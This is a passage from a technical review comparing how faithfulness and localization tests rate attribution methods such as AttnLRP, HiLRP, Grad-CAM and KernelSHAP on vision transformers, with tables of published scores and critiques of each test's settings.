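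The four-patch example shows why subtraction helps. Suppose the unfamiliar look of the masked image lowers the logit by a further 2 points when one patch is missing and by a further 3 points when two or more are missing. The first order's average falls from 2 to −0.2, and the second's falls from 6 to 3.8. From either score alone, a reader would infer a different map, but the difference between the two scores is still 4.

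This cancellation is exact only if the disturbance depends solely on how much of the image is missing. The disturbances from gray on the red car and gray on the sky, for example, would not cancel. Even so, the combined score is clearly better than the score from a single order, and it has a natural zero point, the score of a random ranking.

### Testing the amounts as well as the order

A deletion test uses only the ranking of the patches. A map that scores patch B at 4.1 and patch A at 4.0 is less wrong than one that scores them at 5 and 3, but the test removes B first in both cases and gives the same result.

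The salience-guided faithfulness coefficient takes the amounts into account. Wu, Kang and colleagues, in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024), sort the pixels into groups by score and remove each group on its own. They then compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also has the larger effect on the prediction, the difference between the two scores counts in the map's favour, and otherwise it counts against it. With $s_i \ge s_j$ for the scores of the two groups, the coefficient is

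$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

and ranges from −1 to 1. Let each patch be a group, with 1 and −1 as the scores for C and D. The map with 5 for B and 3 for A has one wrong pair, with a difference of 2, out of a total of 20. Its coefficient is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. The map with 4.1 and 4.0 gets 0.99. In the deletion test, both score 3.2.

Wu and colleagues report that existing tests could not reliably distinguish advanced methods from random maps, whereas their coefficient could. But the coefficient does not test whether the scores are correct as contributions to the logit. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, because both sums grow by the same factor. Removing one group at a time also misses duplicate evidence. If either of two patches is enough to identify the cat, removing just one has no effect, so both look irrelevant.

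### AttnLRP's results from 2024

AttnLRP's case on images rests largely on a deletion test. Achtibat and colleagues ran it on 3,200 ImageNet images, removing individual pixels, filling them with zero and tracking the logit. The scores are areas between the two curves, in logit points:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
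| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| GenAtt | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP and CP-LRP with the epsilon rule differ by 3.66 points. The gamma rule accounts for 3.53 of those points, and AttnLRP's treatment of attention adds the other 0.13.

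KernelSHAP did not win the removal test, which is a little surprising because it estimates each region's contribution by removing random combinations of regions. It used about 100 regions and 2,000 samples per image. It could not rank the pixels within a region, which may have lowered its score. It filled removed regions with 0.5 because filling them with zero gave lower scores, even though the test itself filled with zero.

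Achtibat and colleagues chose the LRP rules using the same kind of test they later used to compare the methods. They tried the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules in different groups of layers. The best combination used $\gamma = 0.25$ in the convolution that embeds the patches, $\gamma = 0.05$ in most linear layers, and the epsilon rule in the linear layers of the attention module. Choosing the rules this way gives AttnLRP some advantage, though they also tuned several of the competing methods, including SmoothGrad and both versions of rollout. The same combination scored best on all three networks, and the lead over GenAtt is more than twofold, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

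### LibraGrad's results reverse the order

Later in 2024, Mehri and colleagues published deletion scores in which GenAtt is far ahead of AttnLRP. They removed the most important parts first on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the accuracy lost, relative to the network's original predictions. Higher is better:

| Method | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| GenAtt | 58.2 | 51.8 |
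| Gradient times input with LibraGrad | 38.6 | 40.5 |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 35.9 |
| Gradient times input | 34.4 | 33.9 |
| CP-LRP | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| Random | 26.5 | 29.5 |

Sampling error can't explain the reversal, since both papers report small uncertainties. The reversal also isn't limited to ImageNet. On ViT-B, GenAtt beat AttnLRP on a set of difficult images (81.3 against 70.8), X-rays (30.0 against 22.8) and pictures of pets (44.1 against 30.3).

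The gamma rule is the most likely cause. In LibraGrad's test on ViT-B, AttnLRP scores almost the same as gradient times input with LibraGrad, which corresponds to CP-LRP with the epsilon rule. This suggests that Mehri and colleagues ran AttnLRP without the gamma rule, although similar scores do not prove it. That would fit better with Achtibat and colleagues' own results, in which CP-LRP with the epsilon rule scored slightly below GenAtt on ViT-B/16.

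But the gamma rule can't be the whole explanation, because the order of CP-LRP and GenAtt reverses between the two tests even when neither uses it. On ViT-L/16, CP-LRP with the epsilon rule scored 4.96 in Achtibat and colleagues' test, far above GenAtt's 2.86. In LibraGrad's test on ViT-L, CP-LRP and the equivalent gradient method both scored more than 11 points below GenAtt.

The tests also differ in ways that probably favour LRP in the first one. Achtibat and colleagues set removed pixels to zero, which suits maps that multiply by the pixel value. Mehri and colleagues list "true token masking" in describing their metrics, so they probably removed whole tokens. In that case, the fine detail in an LRP map gives no advantage, because only the total for each patch matters. Even the pixel test does not require fine detail, since KernelSHAP beat GenAtt with coarser regions than GenAtt's 196 patches.

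Removing parts of the image in both orders and measuring the logit also favours LRP. The logit rises when evidence against the class is removed first, so a map that identifies this evidence scores better on the area between the curves. GenAtt's maps omit such evidence. LibraGrad's main test does not use the second order or a measure that can rise.

Switching from accuracy to another measure may matter less than this suggests. Mehri and colleagues scored eight versions of FullGrad+ in their ablation on EVA2-S, using lost accuracy and the average drop in the output, each for both the true and the predicted class. All four scores ranked the versions identically. However, the versions are closely related, and the comparison covers only one order of removal.

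Implementation is another possible cause. On FlexiViT-L, AttnLRP scored 21.8, barely above the random score of 19.2, while gradient times input with LibraGrad scored 36.4. A gap this large between two closely related methods suggests a missing or unsuitable rule for that network. Errors can also partly offset each other. In the EVA2-S ablation, omitting both the LayerNorm and attention rules lowered the score only about half as much as omitting the LayerNorm rule alone.

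The ranking also varies between networks within LibraGrad's test. GenAtt scores higher than AttnLRP on four of the six large or recent models on which both methods run. AttnLRP scores higher on the other two, EVA2-S (63.5 against 40.7) and BEiT2-L (37.7 against 30.8). LibraGrad's preferred method is not always first either. On ViT-B, it scored below XGradCAM+ (63.9), another gradient method with the same corrections.

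Neither paper therefore supports a general claim that one of these methods is more faithful than the other. It would help considerably to run both methods on one network, with and without the gamma rule, removing pixels and then patches, and measuring both the logit and accuracy. Until then, it seems sensible to give more weight to the test that matches the intended use, such as one that removes patches when the aim is to learn which patches the prediction depends on.

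### Faithfulness Correlation on eight networks

Faithfulness Correlation replaces the ordered removal with random samples. It picks a random set $S$ of pixels, replaces them with a fill, and repeats this many times. The score is the correlation between the relevance in each set and the drop in the output:

$$\text{FC} = \text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{fill}})\Big)$$

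A perfect map of an additive network scores 1, and a map unrelated to the network scores about 0.

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues applied this test to 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin, MaxViT and EfficientViT. The average scores over 1,000 images ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores on single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. A Friedman test gave no evidence that some methods rank consistently higher than others across the networks (p = 0.57). Grad-CAM++ on EfficientViT-B1 had the highest average, but the peak of its map fell inside the object's bounding box less often than a random point would.

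*HiLRP* attributes the problem to the networks, arguing that vision transformers are so robust to masking that hiding an important region often leaves the prediction unchanged. LibraGrad's scores for random removal offer some support for this. The loss of 26.5 points on ViT-B means that the network kept its original answer about three quarters of the time, averaged over the whole course of removal. The losses were smaller on BEiT2-L (18.3) and EVA2-S (21.2), two networks whose pretraining involved predicting hidden parts of images.

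Yet deletion tests separate the methods well on these same networks. FullGrad+ with LibraGrad scored 50.0 on BEiT2-L and 71.7 on EVA2-S, far above random. Removal tests can therefore be informative even when a network is robust to masking, as long as they remove enough of the image. The robustness of transformers is also probably not the main cause of the near-zero correlations, because ResNet-50, a convolutional network, has them too (−0.024 to 0.054).

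The settings seem a more likely cause, especially the size of the sets. Each contained 224 pixels, the default in Quantus, the software library that Nishankar and colleagues used. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each run changed less than half a percent of the image, or about one pixel per 16 × 16 patch if the pixels were scattered randomly. Such a change would have little effect on almost any classifier. The sets also barely differ in total relevance, because each one samples the whole image. If the standard deviation of the pixel scores equals their mean, the total for a set varies by only about 7% from one set to the next.

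A second problem is that Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. Suppose four pixels contribute 3, −3, 1 and −1 to the logit, and the test removes them one at a time. A perfect map has a correlation of 1 with the changes in the output. Taking absolute values changes its scores to 3, 3, 1 and 1, which reduces the correlation to 0. This penalises signed methods such as AttnLRP, which scored −0.009 on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM's maps have no negative values, so this step doesn't affect them. Grad-CAM still did no better overall, so the absolute values can't be the only cause of the low scores.

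The small number of runs explains the noise on single images but not the low averages. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random sets per image instead of the default 100 to limit computation. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, almost exactly what they observed. With 100 runs, this would shrink to about 0.10, but the averages would probably remain near zero.

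Nishankar and colleagues describe the averages as noise because they all lie within one standard deviation of the single-image scores. That is the wrong comparison, because an average over many images varies less than single-image scores do. For 1,000 independent images, chance would move the average by only about 0.007, and more than half of the 90 reported averages are over twice that far from zero. Either many of them reflect small real effects that differ from network to network, which the Friedman test would not detect, or the results contain less independent data than 1,000 independent images would provide. The benchmark used only one random seed, so repeating the test with new seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

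A related measure in the same benchmark, Faithfulness Estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time in a fixed sequence. Its averages ranged more widely, from −0.328 to 0.307, but were also inconsistent across networks. Grad-CAM, for example, scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and Nishankar and colleagues rightly treat this result as inconclusive.

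*HiLRP* limits its conclusion about Faithfulness Correlation to the settings it used and leaves other settings to future work. The natural first step would be to test larger sets of whole patches and keep the signs of the map. If the correlations were still near zero, *HiLRP*'s explanation would be much more convincing.

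## Tests against known answers

Another way to check a relevance map is to compare it with something the tester already knows. These tests differ in what the tester knows and in what remains uncertain:

| What the tester knows | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the object is | Pointing Game | Whether the network used the object or its surroundings |
| Which parts can affect the label | CLEVR-XAI, FunnyBirds, grids of images | Which of those parts the network relied on |
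| Which misleading cue the training images contained | A mark added to every image of one class | How strongly the network relied on the cue |
| What a reference calculation returns | Sampled Shapley values | Whether the reference and the map measure the same thing |

Object locations are the easiest of these to obtain, and recent comparisons that include LRP rely on them heavily.

### Pointing at the object

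The Pointing Game checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the labelled object. Nishankar and colleagues counted a hit if the point fell inside the smallest rectangle around the object. They used 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. The rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point hit them 61% of the time. The plain gradient scored 0.65 on ViT-B, which is barely better than guessing.

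They also measured what share of a map's total, or energy, lies inside the exact outline. The outlines cover 18% of the image on average, so a uniform map scores 0.18. The table compares the two measures for Grad-CAM and for VarGrad, which takes the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image:

| Network | Grad-CAM, Pointing Game | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, Pointing Game | VarGrad, energy |
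|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the rectangle in every image, but about half of the heatmap's energy was off the object. None of the six gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods in this comparison scored above 0.60 on any network. The comparison did not include LRP.

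A low energy score does not prove that a map is wrong. Grad-CAM computes a 7 × 7 grid on the hierarchical networks, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and the map cannot follow an object's outline. The network may also have used the background. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have reported a herd of sheep in a green landscape that contained no sheep. A faithful map of the second mistake would have to highlight the grass, which would count as an error when scored against an object mask.

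Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle. As a control, *HiLRP* included a fixed blob at the image centre, which depends on neither the image nor the network. The blob beat every attribution method on two measures of overlap with the object, average precision and intersection over union. On these images, a high score on either measure may reflect little more than a bias towards the centre.

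### HiLRP's localization scores

HiLRP's Pointing Game scores are high on most hierarchical networks and much lower on the plain ViT-B:

| Network | HiLRP | AttnLRP | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Swin-B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
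| MaxViT-S | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses when parts of the image are hidden. HiLRP also scored 0.98 on CrossViT, a transformer with two branches that attend to each other.

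HiLRP has the highest average over these eight networks, about 0.91, followed by AttnLRP with 0.88. In *HiLRP*'s table, the method's scores range from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's range from 0.80 to 0.90, and the method scores lowest on ViT-B. These results contradict the paper's statements that its method has the smallest spread and scores lowest on MobileViT-v2.

The paper suggests one explanation for the weaker results on plain transformers, which is that global attention spreads relevance over the image. That can't be the whole reason, because DeiT-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B and scored 0.90. The two networks differ mainly in their training, which seems at least as likely a cause.

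The paper's summary compares HiLRP's score of 0.97 on EfficientViT with 0.55 for competing methods, but 0.55 is Grad-CAM's score on EfficientViT-B2. On the same model, SmoothGrad scored 0.92 and the unmodified AttnLRP 0.93, even though AttnLRP's relevance summed to zero. According to the paper, this comparison used 100 images, so the standard error is about 0.02 for a score of 0.96 and 0.05 for a score of 0.70. HiLRP's lead over Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 is far too large to be chance, but its lead over AttnLRP could be. On ViT-B, HiLRP's score is only about two standard errors above the score of a random point.

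HiLRP's table and the earlier benchmark also do not confirm each other independently. They have the same first author, and most of their scores for older methods are identical to two decimals, although the benchmark reports a sample of 1,000 images. AttnLRP's score on ViT-B is an exception, at 0.83 in the benchmark and 0.78 in HiLRP's table.

### LRP under exact masks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) fills part of the gap left by the energy comparison by testing LRP against exact outlines. It used ViT-B/16 and 565 test images from 50 ImageNet-S classes. Each method with adjustable settings was tuned separately on 50 images outside the test set, which makes the comparison fairer than tuning only the new method.

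The first score is the share of positive relevance inside the outline. The second is the area under a deletion curve over the first 20% of pixels, most important first:

| Method | Inside the outline (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing Game, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.615 | 7.60 |
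| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 |
| GenAtt | 0.533 | 7.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| Routing Game, standard settings | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |

Both versions of LRP placed more relevance on the object than any other established method and also did best in the deletion test. The 0.644 is not comparable to the benchmark's maximum of 0.60 because the images and the treatment of negative values differ.

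The Routing Game is the paper's own method. With standard settings, it reproduces the alpha-beta rule for ReLU networks, and it extends that rule to transformers by holding the attention weights fixed. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates relevance on the largest contributions. In effect, the method raises contributions of the same sign to the power $1/\tau$ before dividing the relevance among them. Contributions of 3 and 1 receive 75% and 25% of the relevance at $\tau = 1$, but 90% and 10% at $\tau = 0.5$.

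Tuning for localization lowered $\tau$ to 0.4 and changed some other settings. This raised the share inside the outline from 0.509 to 0.711 but worsened the deletion score from 6.97 to 7.48. The maps concentrated more on the object but were worse at identifying which pixels mattered. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that sharper routing can remove evidence outside the mask that the network used. The lead in localization carried over from ImageNet to Pascal VOC without new tuning (0.459 against 0.413 for Transformer Attribution).

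The same study shows that the Pointing Game can favor methods that give every pixel in a region the same value. KernelSHAP, which does this, scored highest, at 0.961, although only 0.565 of its positive relevance was on the object. Its highest "point" is a whole region, and the test counted a hit if any pixel in that region was inside the object's outline. When the test instead drew one random pixel from the region, KernelSHAP no longer scored highest.

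### Why Grad-CAM fails on linear attention

Grad-CAM multiplies each channel of a late feature map by the channel's average gradient, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. It works well on Swin and MaxViT but fails on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. *HiLRP* attributes the failure to linear attention leaving no spatial feature map at the end of the network.

The earlier benchmark contradicts this. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's feature map was 7 × 7, the same size as in Swin and PVT, but that feature strength varied unusually little across positions. Over 20 images, the variation was 0.29 of the mean, compared with 0.56 for Swin. They attribute this to linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image, so the features at a position no longer mainly describe that part of the image.

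The direct inspection is the better evidence, but the explanation is incomplete. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on ViT-B, which also has global attention, and 1.00 on MobileViT-v2, which uses another form of linear-complexity attention. The cause must be more specific to EfficientViT, such as its layers or training.

Cancellation between channels could explain why flat features produce a map with a sharp peak in the wrong place. Suppose two channels have the values (10, 10, 11) and (10, 11, 10) at three positions, with gradient weights of 1 and −1. The weighted sum is (0, −1, 1), and setting the negative value to zero gives (0, 0, 1). The third position then receives all the attribution because of a small difference between two nearly uniform channels.

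Nishankar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the EfficientViT family using only the last feature map. Features from earlier layers may be less mixed, so they are worth testing before ruling out Grad-CAM for these models.

### CLEVR-XAI: questions about simple scenes

The designer of a synthetic image can control which objects are relevant to the answer to a question. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What colour is the small metal cube?", and the benchmark provides the exact outline of every object the question concerns. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions with one target object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparison or spatial relations.

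The plain surface carries no information about the answer, which avoids the problem of background cues in the example of the cow on the beach. The objects are placed at random, so a map that always highlights the centre should score poorly. Each image comes with several questions, so a good map must change with the question.

Arras and colleagues proposed two scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of relevance inside the target's outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the outline, taking as many pixels as the outline contains. If the target covers 200 pixels and 150 of the 200 highest-ranked pixels are on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. Neither score requires a map to cover the target evenly, since a network might recognise a cube from one corner.

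Even here, the outline does not mark everything the network used. To find the small metal cube, a network may have to rule out a large metal cube beside it. The test counts relevance on the large cube as an error, though it may be correct. A map can also highlight the target without explaining the answer, as the z-plus maps did in Sixt and Landgraf's experiment with coloured shapes.

The original study compared ten methods on a Relation Network, which extracts features by convolution and compares them in pairs, so its results do not show how LRP's newer attention rules would perform on such questions.

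### FunnyBirds: removing one part at a time

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A tester can remove parts of a bird without leaving a grey hole in the image. To test the importance of the beak, for example, the software renders the same bird again without one.

Half of the training images had randomly chosen parts missing, so a bird without a beak is a familiar kind of input. For such images, the network learned to accept every species that matched the remaining parts. A network did no better than random guessing on images with all five parts removed, which confirms that the background does not reveal the species.

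The benchmark adds up a map's relevance within each part and then measures three properties:

- Completeness: whether the parts that the map marks as important are enough to identify the bird, and whether the map leaves out parts that had no effect.
- Correctness: whether the ranking of the parts matches the effect of removing each one.
- Contrastivity: whether maps for two other species highlight the parts that each of them shares with the bird in the image.

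For correctness, suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet lowers the logit by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a map assigns these parts scores of 3, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Only the beak and wings are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.9. The benchmark rescales this to between 0 and 1, which gives 0.95. An unrelated map would score about 0.5.

These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
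|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | – |

Transformer Attribution came first overall, but its lead over integrated gradients was small. When Hesse and colleagues trained the transformer a second time, the mean score for integrated gradients changed by 0.035, nearly as much as the lead. Transformer Attribution's correctness score of 0.74 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.48. Gradient times input was no better than chance at ranking the parts, and Grad-CAM was no better than chance at telling species apart. Rollout cannot produce a map for a particular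 species, but it ranked the parts slightly better than Transformer Attribution did.

Taking absolute values of integrated gradients lowered contrastivity from 0.91 to 0.74, so the sign evidently carries information about which class a part supports. This is another reason for caution about the absolute values in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark.

Hesse and colleagues caution that removing parts one at a time gives "ground truth" importance only for a simplified network that treats each part separately. Duplicate evidence is therefore a problem here too. One of the completeness checks also gives a full score to a map that highlights any sufficient set of parts, even if the network relied on a different set.

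*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the FunnyBirds benchmark, testing variants of integrated gradients on the three networks that come with it (ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT-B). None of these is a hierarchical transformer or a transformer–CNN hybrid. The published transformer results also predate AttnLRP, and Transformer Attribution does not decompose the logit. Applying HiLRP to a Swin or MaxViT trained on FunnyBirds would be a much harder test than the Pointing Game, and Nishankar and colleagues list the dataset for future work.

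### Grids of images and planted cues

The grid test, which Böhle and colleagues used on B-cos transformers, works with ordinary photographs. Because every image in the grid contains an object, the test can reveal a failure that checking against an object box would miss.

LeGrad adds up gradients of the attention maps over all layers. In Wróbel and colleagues' tests on DINO-B, it placed 82.3% of its relevance inside the object's box, second only to their own method, DAVE. But it scored 29.0% in the grid test, where chance is 25%, so it barely distinguished one class from another even though it found the objects. AttnLRP did worse than LeGrad in the box test but better in the grid test.

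Hesse and colleagues note that a grid may be unlike anything in the training data, a problem FunnyBirds avoids. In a transformer, tokens from different images in the grid can also attend to each other. If a dog in one corner lowers the "cat" logit by drawing attention away from the cat, a faithful map may have to give the dog some relevance.

In a planted-cue test, unlike an object-mask test, the correct attribution lies outside the object. Suppose every training photograph of a horse has a small tag in one corner and no other photograph does. The network will probably learn to use the tag, and a map that highlights only the horse would then be misleading. Arras and colleagues call networks that rely on such accidental cues "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

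A network may not use a planted cue, so the tester has to check. If adding the tag to an unmarked horse raises the "horse" logit from 4 to 9, the tag matters. If the logit barely moves, a map that ignores the tag is correct. The backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset are a built-in cue of this kind, though the studies described earlier used them to find heads rather than to score heatmaps.

Planted cues would be especially useful for comparing LRP rules in transformers. A planted tag could raise the logit through its own values or by changing where other tokens attend. AttnLRP gives some relevance to the second route, but CP-LRP gives it none. The 2026 LRP comparisons described here use boxes, outlines and reference calculations, so they leave this difference largely untested. The difference matters in practice because researchers already use attributions to find and correct misleading cues,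 as *Playing the Network Backward* notes.

### Shapley values as a reference

The last kind of test compares a map with a slower calculation that has clearer properties. *HiLRP* uses Shapley values, which also support AttnLRP's equal split. Here the contributors are image segments, which are small regions of similar colour. The calculation hides every segment behind a fill, then reveals them one by one. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the logit when it appears, taken over all possible orders.

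For example, suppose either of an animal's eyes is enough to add 6 points to the "cat" logit, and an ear always adds 2. The first eye revealed adds 6 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over all orders gives each eye a Shapley value of 3 and the ear 2. Hiding one eye at a time would give both eyes zero, so Shapley values handle duplicate evidence better.

But the result depends on how the image is segmented, even when the image and the network stay the same. If the segmentation divides the eyes into four smaller segments, any one of which is enough for the 6 points, each gets only 1.5 and ranks below the ear.

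The values also depend on the fill. They add up to the difference between the logit of the full image and the logit of the completely filled one. If those logits are 8 and 1, the values total 7, while an exact LRP map would total 8. A grey paw gets zero under a fill of the same grey, because revealing it changes no pixels, but it might get several points under a black fill.

The number of possible orders is far too large to try them all, so *HiLRP* sampled 64 per image on 50 images. It then computed the rank correlation between each method's maps and the Shapley values. The 95% intervals are about ±0.06:

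| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

On Swin and PVT, HiLRP and Grad-CAM agree with the reference about equally well, and both do clearly better than the gradient methods. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM barely agrees with the reference, which confirms its failure there without using object labels. HiLRP's lead over SmoothGrad on that network is much smaller, and their intervals overlap slightly.

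This agreement with Shapley values is better evidence for HiLRP than its Pointing Game scores, because a central blob has no built-in advantage and the reference depends on the network. It supports LRP on these networks more than it supports HiLRP's particular rules, since the table does not include AttnLRP. The agreement is only moderate, which may be partly due to sampling noise in the Shapley values and partly because the methods have different purposes. *Playing the Network Backward* describes Shapley methods as measuring what inputs contribute relative to a baseline, and backward methods as describing how relevance moves through the network.

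The result also weakens *HiLRP*'s argument that Faithfulness Correlation fails because modern transformers are robust to masking. The Shapley values are also computed by hiding parts of the image, yet on EfficientViT-B2 they separate HiLRP from Grad-CAM by a wide margin. Hiding whole segments evidently produces a usable signal, so the near-zero correlations are more likely due to hiding only 224 pixels at a time.

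Shapley values are another reason to doubt that the object mask is the ideal attribution. In the ViT-B/16 comparison, KernelSHAP, which estimates these values, placed only 0.565 of its positive relevance inside the object's outline, less than AttnLRP did. Some of the remainder is estimation error, and some comes from segments that straddle the object's edge. But if any of it reflects the network's use of the surroundings, a map that put all its relevance on the object would be less faithful, despite a perfect localization score.
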